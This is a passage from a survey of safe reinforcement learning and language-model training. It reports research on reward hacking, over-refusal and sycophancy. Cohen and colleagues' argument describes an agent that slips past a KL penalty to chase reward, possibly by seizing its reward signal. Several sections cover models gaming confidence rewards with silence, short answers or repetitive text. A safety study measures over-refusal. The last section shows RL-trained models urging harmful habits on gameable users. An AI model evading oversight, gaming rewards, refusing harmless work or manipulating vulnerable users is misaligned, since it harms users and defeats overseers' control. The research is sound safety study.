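Designers of a walking robot may have a controller that can usually restore its balance but no proof that it always will. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works with such a controller. The learner acts while the robot's height and tilt are close to those of normal standing. Once they leave this region, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot is back inside. The region starts small and grows steadily during training. It follows a schedule up to a final size that the designers choose, unlike safe regions that an agent extends by measuring danger.

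The learner itself can start from an untrained network because the recovery policy protects it. But PPO assumes that the policy it is updating chose all the actions. If the recovery policy chose some of them, an ordinary update gives the learner credit or blame for actions it did not choose.

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy gradient but still counts later rewards in the return. It can leave these steps out because the log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the learner's actions, the recovery policy's actions and the environment's responses. Only the terms for the learner's actions depend on its parameters, so the other terms have zero gradient. SafeExplorer also adds a term that trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

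Daneshmand and colleagues ran each method ten times on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Go1, a commercial robot dog. Recovery RL, as adapted for this comparison, uses the same recovery policy but treats the learner's proposed actions as if the robot had carried them out. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no recovery policy and limit the expected number of falls.

| Method | Training falls, HalfCheetah | Training falls, Ant | Training falls, Go1 | Final reward, Ant |
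|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL (adapted) | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO, and its final rewards were at least as high. The constrained methods fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, and CPO also did on Ant, but both earned less reward there. On the Go1, they fell thousands of times and exceeded their limits.

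These factors exclude the falls that occur while training the recovery policy. If all of those falls are counted toward a single training run, the reductions shrink to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8. Reusing the recovery policy would spread those falls over several runs, but the smaller factors apply for a designer who has to train it on the real robot.

The quality of the recovery policy also matters. On Ant it succeeded in only 70–91% of its interventions, compared with 97–100% on the other robots. All 10 runs on Ant reached the target reward when the agent imitated only successful recoveries, but at most 2 of 10 did without that rule. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried weak recovery policies on another walking robot, it fell about three times as often as with PPO alone. They recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

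The recovery policy also stays active after training. The trained Ant agent had learned much about avoiding falls but needed the protection. With the recovery policy switched off, it still earned a reward of 3,124 but fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 times for PPO.

### When the reference is unsafe

Staying close to a reference policy does not help an agent meet a cost limit if the reference itself breaks that limit. In the earlier table, an agent penalised for leaving the coin-flipping policy still goes left 53% of the time at τ = 5. A stronger penalty could lower this only to 50%, so no value of τ can meet a limit of 10%.

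An unsafe reference may nevertheless contain useful skills. A human driver's recorded laps show how to follow a track even if the driver brakes more often than the designers allow. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, propose a method for such cases, first released in 2020, called SPACE. Each update has three steps:

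1. A TRPO step improves the task return while staying close to the previous policy.
2. If the result is too far from the reference, the algorithm moves it to the nearest policy within a set distance.
3. If the result exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm moves it to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

SPACE limits both the size of each step and the total distance from the reference policy, but gives the cost limit priority. The permitted distance starts small. When an update raises the cost or lowers the return, the distance grows in proportion to the square of the gap between the current cost and its limit. If the reference is unsafe, this growth continues until the permitted region includes some policies that meet the limit.

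Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five tasks, including traffic control and a racing game in which the car could brake at most five times. The reference for the racing game came from a human player's laps and scored very poorly. SPACE first moved closer to it and later away from it. Across all tasks, SPACE averaged 40% more reward than competing methods, with a tenth of the violations, and was the only method that ended within the cost limit every time. In a simpler task of moving in a circle, letting the permitted distance from the reference grow gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

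The competing methods included fixed and fading penalties for distance from the reference, and both did worse. However, the paper sets the penalty weight to 1 in all experiments, and its fading formula raises that weight to a power, so the fading penalty would not have faded. A well-tuned penalty might have done better.

SPACE also doesn't make the first policies safe. It estimates costs from the agent's own episodes and needs some updates to bring an unsafe policy within the limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted distance may not grow enough to include the best policy.

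### When the reference only predicts a trusted policy

For language models, the reference is usually a network trained to predict what people would write, and it only approximates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty can therefore fail to restrain a capable agent, even if the people the network imitates would never do what the designers fear.

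The five cells show how an agent can stay close to an imitator but far from the person it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never goes left, but an imitator that has seen only some of that person's choices gives left a probability of 1%. The imitator's training error, usually measured as the KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the imitator's, is only 0.01. An agent penalised for diverging from the imitator can still go left 18% of the time at τ = 0.2. Its KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.37, but its divergence from the trusted person is infinite because that person never goes left.

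More data would reduce the 1% in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns situations that have never occurred before. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour. It gives shorter programs more initial weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

For any program that has predicted the person well, one can build a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on chooses actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If this addition takes Δ bits, the second program starts with at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's weight. Because E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.

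The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 1/2^Δ once E occurs. If an agent adopts this behaviour, its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. With Δ = 20, the minimum probability is about one in a million and the maximum divergence is about 14 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Spread over a million actions, that is 0.000014 nats per action, which would look negligible to anyone monitoring the average.

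Δ can be small because the addition needs only a description of E, a description of the reward, one more number, and a short program that searches for good actions. Δ grows with more training data, because more of the simplest events have already occurred, but it grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

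The danger also depends on near-maximal reward requiring harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and on the agent being capable enough to find that behaviour. The ideal imitator also cannot be built. A real network might rule out strange behaviour more firmly or less firmly than the ideal, and the theorem does not establish which.

Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for part of the effect in a real model, Mixtral. The model played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained with PPO played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. The same Mixtral model served as the reference. The conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent had a fixed KL budget for all of it instead of a penalty. A constant penalty had proved hard to tune because it was either too strong for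 the agent to learn or too weak to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, but later ones used almost none because the original model predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

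A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the argument implies. They also found that silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the KL divergence per token was lower, and they conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence.

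The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple behaviour with little penalty. It does not test the more alarming claim that the simple behaviour will be a general search for reward, because the behaviour observed was silence, which is simple for other reasons. The harm was also mild, and the results come from six trained agents. Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh because it had learned to earn too little reward.

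One proposed alternative is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose the person can go left or right, and three models put the probability of left at 0%, 1% and 3%. The lowest probabilities are then 0% for left and 97% for right. The remaining 3% is the probability that the agent asks a human for help.

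If the set of models includes the true one, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, and it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. A KL budget measured against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured against the person. In earlier work, Cohen and two colleagues also proved that requests for help become rare over time.

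No one can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues did not test an approximation. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks could replace the set of models, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. If every network gave the same harmful action a small probability, the lowest of those probabilities would still be above zero, and the agent could exploit it as before.

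## Intrinsic rewards in the training of language models

In the experiment with the silent teacher, a separate program scored the conversation. Other training methods compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities, or from agreement among its answers. These methods need no external scorer, but they can reward a model for becoming more certain without becoming more accurate.

Reinforcement training starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model samples several answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action is the next token. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value function. It compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

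advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

A verifiable reward is a task reward based on a check that a program can run, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. The main reason for trying intrinsic rewards instead is that known solutions and good tests take a lot of work to produce.

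### Certainty and surprise

Researchers use "intrinsic" for two signals that have opposite effects. A confidence reward rises with the model's certainty about what it writes, while a curiosity bonus is higher when the model writes something to which it had assigned a low probability.

One confidence reward is self-certainty, which Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, define as

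r_int = (1/T) · Σ over tokens of KL(U ‖ p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's probability distribution for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With only two possible tokens, a 50/50 split would score 0, a 90/10 split 0.51 and a 99/1 split 1.61.

Curiosity-Driven Exploration, the method in *CDE*, uses this bonus:

r_int = −(1/T) · Σ over tokens of log π(token | prompt and text so far)

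An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 earns 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 earns 0.69. Removing the minus sign from the formula gives a confidence reward, known as trajectory-level entropy. Because the two rewards have opposite signs, evidence that one is harmful is not evidence against the other.

Visit counts are a more familiar curiosity signal, but they worked badly for text. When *CDE* grouped answers by a numerical summary of their content, most fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts could not distinguish new reasoning from old.

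### When confidence is the whole reward

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five confidence signals, each used without a task reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems and tuned the settings separately for each signal. All five signals eventually made the model worse, but in different ways.

| Signal | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
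|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the most common final answer among the samples | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

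The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens but only 0.00003 for a hundred, so the probability signal favours short answers. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that advantage but favours answers padded with predictable text. For example, if an answer has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 50 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.26 without improving the answer.

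Training with majority voting or self-certainty did not collapse during one pass through the problems. He and colleagues then combined the most stabilising settings and ran training for longer, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

Jin and colleagues tested four confidence signals as intrinsic rewards for programming. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning and trained it on 6,753 problems. For comparison, they trained the same model by GRPO with a verifiable reward from test cases. Neither setup used a KL penalty.

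| Measure | Early in training | Step 100, confidence rewards | Step 100, verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Trajectory entropy here is the average surprise of the chosen tokens, so a value near zero means the model writes almost the same thing every time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained on token-level entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, higher than the 15.4% reached with the verifiable reward at step 100. Its score then declined, but the model trained on self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200.

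There is stronger evidence that entropy falls than that answers get shorter. In longer runs with the same number of answers per problem, training with three of the four signals ended with almost no entropy and answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum. Jin and colleagues say the answers grew from their initial length, which is hard to reconcile with the short answers at step 100.

Model size also matters. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, self-certainty reached 41.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 34.6% for the verifiable reward, and its lead lasted until training stopped at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two were about equal. Longer training might have caused a collapse, but this result shows that confidence rewards don't always do worse than verifiable ones.

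A model damaged by confidence training can also be a poor starting point for further training. Jin and colleagues took versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on self-certainty and trained each for another 40 steps on the verifiable reward. The version from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on the verifiable reward from the beginning, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. The damage did not always last, as a model trained for 105 steps on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8%.

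### Why the scores rise first

Confidence rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. He and colleagues show this for majority voting with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the most common answer has probability p, optimising fully against the current policy changes it to

p_new = p · exp(1/τ) / [ p · exp(1/τ) + 1 − p ]

With τ = 1, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Each update in actual training takes only part of this step, so the probability rises more slowly. He and colleagues prove that it converges to 1 if the same answer remains the most common and every update makes that answer more probable.

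Training a model to favor its most common answer can improve accuracy without teaching it anything new. Suppose that, on each of 60 problems, the model answers correctly 60% of the time. On each of another 40, it is right 20% of the time, and its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 44%. If it always gave its most common answer, it would get the first 60 problems right and the other 40 wrong, so its accuracy would rise to 60%.

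The theorem alone predicts a plateau at 60%, because the model would keep giving the right answer to the first group. A collapse means the common answers have changed. In one run by He and colleagues, with the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, by step 200 the majority-voting reward almost never agreed with the true reward. This probably happened because all problems share the same network parameters, so making the model more certain on one problem can change its answers to others.

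Results with different numbers of training problems support this explanation. Training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. The KL divergence from the initial model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference seems small for such different outcomes, so the total amount of drift may matter less than which behaviour changes.

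Training improved scores on two maths competitions even when it used 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. Some of the early gain must therefore come from something other than rewarding correct answers. Some may come from learning the required answer format. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) report that before training on self-certainty, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it had to put its final answer in a box. By step 40 of training, it scored 72.9%. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in so few steps.

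The comparison with random rewards in the code study supports the same conclusion. When Jin and colleagues allowed their 1.5-billion-parameter model longer answers during training, it scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards and 14.5% with the best confidence signal. An early rise in the score is therefore weak evidence that a confidence signal can identify good answers.

Further training also makes the signal less informative. Jin and colleagues found that self-certainty training raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. This would make confidence less useful as a safety signal.

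The initial policy affects how soon collapse occurs. He et al. trained two related models with majority voting. Agreement with the true reward fell nearly to zero for the base model, as described above, but stayed above 80% for a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The same fine-tuned model collapsed in the code study, so a good initial policy can protect a model under one signal and task without protecting it under others.

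### Adding curiosity to a verifiable reward

Curiosity-Driven Exploration keeps the verifiable reward, r_task, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It adds the surprise bonus with a cap:

r = r_task + ω · min( |r_task| / κ, α · r_int )

The weight ω can change during training, α scales the bonus before the cap applies, and κ sets the cap. The experiments used α = 1 and κ = 3, so when ω was 1, the bonus was at most a third of the size of the task reward. A correct answer earned between 1 and 1.33, and an incorrect one between −1 and −0.67. Surprising correct answers earned the most and confident mistakes the least, but every correct answer earned more than any incorrect one.

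The cap offers less protection when every answer to a problem is wrong. Suppose three wrong answers have surprise values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With ω = 1, their rewards are −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, giving advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update therefore makes the most surprising wrong answer more probable. Its advantage is close to the 1.41 that a single correct answer among three would have without the bonus.

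As in PPO with rescaled advantages, reducing the bonus's weight barely changes this. Such a group stops affecting the update only when ω reaches zero or all its answers reach the cap, which may help explain how the choice of schedule affected the results.

The *CDE* experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and four maths benchmarks, again without a KL penalty. All versions with a bonus had the same cap.

| Training reward | Average score, % |
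|---|---|
| Verifiable reward only | 48.2 |
| With bonus, constant weight | 48.2 |
| With bonus, linear fade | 48.7 |
| With bonus, cosine fade | 49.7 |
| With bonus, staircase schedule | 50.6 |

The staircase schedule keeps the weight high early in training and then removes the bonus abruptly. With a constant weight, the model's entropy kept fluctuating. *CDE* concludes that the model needs strong exploration early on and that gentler schedules weaken the bonus too soon. Alternatively, a gradual fade may leave the bonus at nearly full strength in groups where all the answers are equally right or wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the differences in score are small.

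A bonus that shrinks on its own may not need a schedule. The same paper also gave PPO a bonus based on disagreement among several value estimates for the same text. The bonus's weight stayed constant, but the disagreement fell steadily as the model saw more similar answers. With 16 value estimates, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

### Curiosity when people's preferences set the task reward

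Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no single correct answer for a program to check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the task reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training a language model with this reward often makes its answers to the same prompt more alike.

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) try to preserve variety with a bonus based on a small network's error in predicting how the next token will change the language model's internal representation of the text. They also keep the reward model's score and a KL penalty.

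In the experiments, the method did not give this bonus to a token that was the model's most probable choice, because there is little to explore where the model has only one sensible continuation. Sun and colleagues also rescale the bonus within each answer.

| Gemma-2B on summaries | Variety of wording | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.404 | −0.52 |
| Ordinary training from human feedback | 0.213 | 0.90 |
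| With the curiosity bonus | 0.284 | 0.95 |

The bonus restored part of the lost variety without lowering the score. Results on other models were similar, although two models scored slightly lower with the bonus on the instruction-following task. The scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they would not reveal a flaw in it that the policy had learned to exploit. The comparison also changes several things at once, so it does not show how much the restriction on tokens contributes.

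### Two confidence signals and no task reward

Joarder and colleagues tried to make training stable without any task reward. Their method combines self-certainty with an agreement signal, the share of sampled answers that reach the same final result. It also adds a small reward for putting the answer in the required box.

The two signals fail in different ways. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on self-certainty alone, its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. When they trained it on agreement alone, its responses became longer and more varied in wording but increasingly gave the same final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K then fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps. A short, confident template can satisfy self-certainty, and a shared wrong answer can satisfy agreement. Combining the signals is meant to make each harder to exploit.

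Because the signals also have different scales, the method computes a separate advantage for each and then averages the two. When Joarder and colleagues instead added the raw rewards before computing an advantage, self-certainty dominated the updates and the best GSM8K score fell from 73.0% to 69.4%.

The last component is a targeted penalty. For each token, the algorithm multiplies how far the log-probability is above the average by how far the advantage is above the average. A high product usually means that the token is already probable and that the update would make it more probable. For the 2% of tokens with the highest products, the algorithm penalizes any change from the policy that generated the batch. Like a trust region, this penalty does not tie the model to its initial policy.

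| Training reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B | Best GSM8K score, % | Score late in training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 |
| Agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-certainty, targeted penalty | 72.6 | below 1 |
| Both signals | 73.2 | 1.1 |
| Both signals, targeted penalty | 73.0 | 64.9 |
| Verifiable reward | 74.9 | 73.2 |

The late scores come from step 340, except for the runs using agreement alone and self-certainty with the penalty, which stopped at step 280. Combining the signals delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Adding the penalty to self-certainty did not prevent it either. At this size, the model remained usable only with both signals and the penalty, and even then it lost eight percentage points from its best score. Joarder and colleagues did not test agreement with the penalty but without self-certainty, so the need for self-certainty is less clear than the need for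 agreement.

The penalty mattered less for a model with 3 billion parameters. When trained with both signals, this model finished at about 80% on GSM8K whether or not the penalty was used, but on a harder maths test the penalty raised its final score from 47.4% to 62.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so a different random seed could change when a collapse occurs, or perhaps whether it occurs.

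### What accounts for the stability

A verifiable reward was enough to prevent collapse over the periods tested. In the code study, it worked without a cap, a schedule or a KL penalty, while every confidence signal led to collapse under the same settings. When Joarder and colleagues added their targeted penalty to training with a verifiable reward, GSM8K accuracy after 200 steps was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% without the penalty. The penalty therefore improved accuracy modestly but was not needed to prevent collapse.

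An ordinary KL penalty was a poor substitute for a task reward. Joarder and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.005 in every run, including those that fell to zero. In the code study, a penalty with the same weight slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

Curiosity-Driven Exploration includes no experiment without the cap, so the cap's effect is unknown. The schedule clearly affected the final score and how steadily entropy settled. The model did not collapse without the schedule, since with a constant bonus weight it scored as well as it did when trained without a bonus.

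These mixtures also do not show how much verified feedback a *confidence* reward would need. The two methods that keep a task reward add curiosity, which counteracts the entropy loss that ruins confidence training. Jin and colleagues suggest combining confidence with occasional verified rewards as future work, but did not test it. Such a test could vary the share of problems with known answers to find the share at which the model stops collapsing.

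## Whether safety in the starting checkpoint survives reinforcement learning

Confidence rewards often make a language model collapse. A verifiable task reward can prevent this without keeping the model safe. A model rewarded only for solving maths problems gets no reward for refusing to help steal a password. Any tendency to refuse must come from its initial policy, and later updates may weaken that tendency.

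### What a safe start means for a language model

The initial policy of a language model is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. A safe start is a checkpoint that learned to refuse harmful requests in one of the earlier stages.

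The studies in this section only compare how often models give harmful answers and set no limit on that rate, so "safe" here means safer than some other checkpoint.

Safety during training also matters less for a language model than for a robot, because a harmful answer written during training usually reaches nobody unless the model can use tools or talk to real users. The main concern is the policy that training produces.

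### How researchers score refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to 300 prompts from each of nine collections. Some prompts were direct requests for something harmful, and others were jailbreaks, which hide the request in a role-play, a story or coded language. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer gave harmful help. On a sample of 500 prompts, three other language models agreed with its judgements about 98% of the time.

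This measure has several weaknesses:

- It uses one answer per prompt, the one the model reaches by always choosing the most probable token. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time when it samples its answers, a user who asks 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting help.
- With 300 prompts, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%.
- An average can hide large differences. One of the safer models in the study complied with 1% of the requests in one collection and 20% in another.
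- A model can score well because it is incapable. Before any safety training, the small model Llama-3.2-1B complied with only 13% of the prompts in a jailbreak collection called WildJailbreak, but it also solved fewer than 1% of school maths problems.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues showed how close training can bring a model to refusing everything by varying the share of harmful prompts in their training data while keeping the total amount fixed. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

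| Harmful prompts in the training data | Attack success rate, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Average score on general tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 1.1 | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 9.7 | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7 | 34.9 | 79.8 |
| All | 0.0 | 88.0 | 45.0 |

Between the 25% and 75% mixtures, the general score hardly changed while over-refusal more than tripled. A developer who tested only on attacks and general tasks would have chosen the 75% mixture and produced a model that refuses a third of the harmless requests in the test.

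### Safety mid-training

Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, in supervised fine-tuning or later. Zhao and colleagues moved it to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. They reasoned that refusing well, like answering well, requires working out what the user wants, recalling relevant facts and considering the consequences, so a model that learned both together might still refuse harmful requests after later training on only ordinary tasks.

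They started from about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless. The harmless ones included general instructions, conversations and maths problems. Of the harmful ones, three-quarters were direct requests and the rest were jailbreaks. Each prompt came with a label, safe or unsafe, and a reference answer. The pretrained model itself then turned each prompt into training text:

1. It wrote a short document under seven fixed headings, which cover the task, its goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to check the facts.
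2. Using this document and the reference answer, it wrote out its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the results. It accepted only those that passed every item on a list and scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality. Rejected prompts got up to three more rounds.

For a request to steal someone's login details, the document would list loss of privacy as a consequence and legitimate account recovery as something to suggest to the user. For a maths problem, the same headings would cover the solution strategy and a way to check it.

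The resulting dataset had about 367,000 records and 200 million tokens, and the model trained on it once. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of Qwen3. They then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 examples, either an even mix of harmful requests and general tasks or general tasks only. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent, leaving out two of the nine collections because some of the training prompts came from the same sources.

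| Stage | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 30.4 | 34.1 | 25.4 |
| Pretrained, then general-only fine-tuning | 26.3 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Safety mid-training | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Safety mid-training, then mixed fine-tuning | 8.9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Safety mid-training, then general-only fine-tuning | 11.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

Fine-tuning on general tasks alone raised the attack success rate of the mid-trained models by 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the safety survived. General scores did not drop, and the mid-trained 4B model scored 74.9% on general tasks after either kind of fine-tuning.

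The second row shows that safety does not always fall when training leaves it out. General-only fine-tuning made all three pretrained models safer, and for the 8B model it worked slightly better than the mixed version, which left the rate at 12.6%. One likely reason is that each general example came with an instruction to be "a helpful and safe AI assistant" and to consider the consequences of a response. The safety tests used the same instruction. A developer who fine-tunes on plain maths solutions without this instruction might see a larger loss of safety.

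The stage at which the model saw the data also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues used the generated reasoning for supervised fine-tuning instead of mid-training, the 4B model complied with only 3.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 73.3% after standard fine-tuning. But some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, and average compliance on the seven other collections was still 22.8%. Mid-training on the same reasoning lowered that average to 7.5%. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model to refuse a familiar style of attack, while mid-training had a broader effect.

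Safety also held up better when the model had written its own mid-training text. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the text, Qwen3-1.7B's attack success rate over all nine collections rose from 12.6% before fine-tuning to 26.9% after general-only fine-tuning. With text Qwen3-1.7B had written itself, the rate rose only from 8.8% to 12.5%. Some of this difference may come from the later fine-tuning examples, because in a separate test with the 4B model, examples written by Claude also weakened safety somewhat.

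### Reinforcement learning without safety prompts

In the test most relevant to a safe start, Zhao and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained the 1.7B and 4B models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each. Qwen3-32B scored the answers on a five-point scale, judging both safety and helpfulness for harmful requests but only how well the model had done the task for general ones.

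Zhao and colleagues trained each model in two ways, once on a balanced mixture of safety and general prompts and once on general prompts alone, with no reward for safety. They ran each version from two starting points, the pretrained model and the model after safety mid-training.

Leaving out the safety prompts lowered Qwen3-4B's final safety score (100 minus the attack success rate) by 13.2 points when training began from the ordinary checkpoint and by 1.4 points when it began from the mid-trained one. Performance on general tasks hardly changed, and the 1.7B model showed the same pattern.

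These figures compare two final models, one trained with safety prompts and one without, so they don't measure how much safety each model lost during training. For example, if an ordinary starting checkpoint has a safety score of 66, and training raises it to 90 with safety prompts and to 77 without them, the difference is 13 points even though the model became safer both times.

The mid-trained model also had less to gain from safety prompts, because its attack success rate was already low. Including them could improve its score by only a few points, so one would expect a small difference between training with and without them, whether or not the model's safety is unusually durable.

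When reinforcement learning included safety prompts, the mid-trained 4B model finished 5.9 points safer than the one that started from ordinary pretraining. Without safety prompts, the gap was 17.7 points. A developer who plans to train only on general tasks therefore ends up with a much safer model by starting from the mid-trained checkpoint.

The ordinary starting checkpoint was a pretrained model with no refusal training. The test therefore shows that some prior safety training is better than none, but not that mid-training protects a model through reinforcement learning better than the usual refusal training would. Mid-training did outperform other safety methods in the fine-tuning experiments, but those models did not go on to reinforcement learning.

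The general-only reward did not favour harmful behaviour either. A model got no extra reward for a good maths answer if it also became willing to help a thief. The experiment tests whether safety survives a reward that ignores it, which is easier than surviving one that rewards harm.

### When the reward pays for harmful advice

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied a reward of that kind in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Another language model played the user and predicted how satisfied that person would be with each answer.

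Half of the users wanted sound advice. The other half, which the paper calls "gameable", wanted encouragement for something harmful or agreement with their political views. The models talked to both kinds in three environments:

- In Therapy Talk, the model acted as a therapist for people with continuing problems such as heavy drinking. Its notes stated outright that some of these patients were easily influenced.
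- In Action Advice, it was a general assistant, and users asked whether to start doing something harmful. Only the tone of their messages revealed which of them were looking for approval.
- In Political QA, users asked about political topics, and some were much more fixed in their views than others.

In one example from Action Advice, a trained model urged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin, but advised a stressed new parent who asked about smoking to speak to a doctor.

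GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues subtracted the average score for ordinary users from the average for gameable ones and recorded the largest gap reached during training. The gap measures only selective exploitation, so a model that encouraged everyone equally would have a gap of zero, however harmful it was.

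The models did not have to do harm to earn reward. In the two advice environments, asking the user questions also raised predicted satisfaction. In Therapy Talk, the larger models earned high rewards with much less harmful encouragement than the smaller ones.

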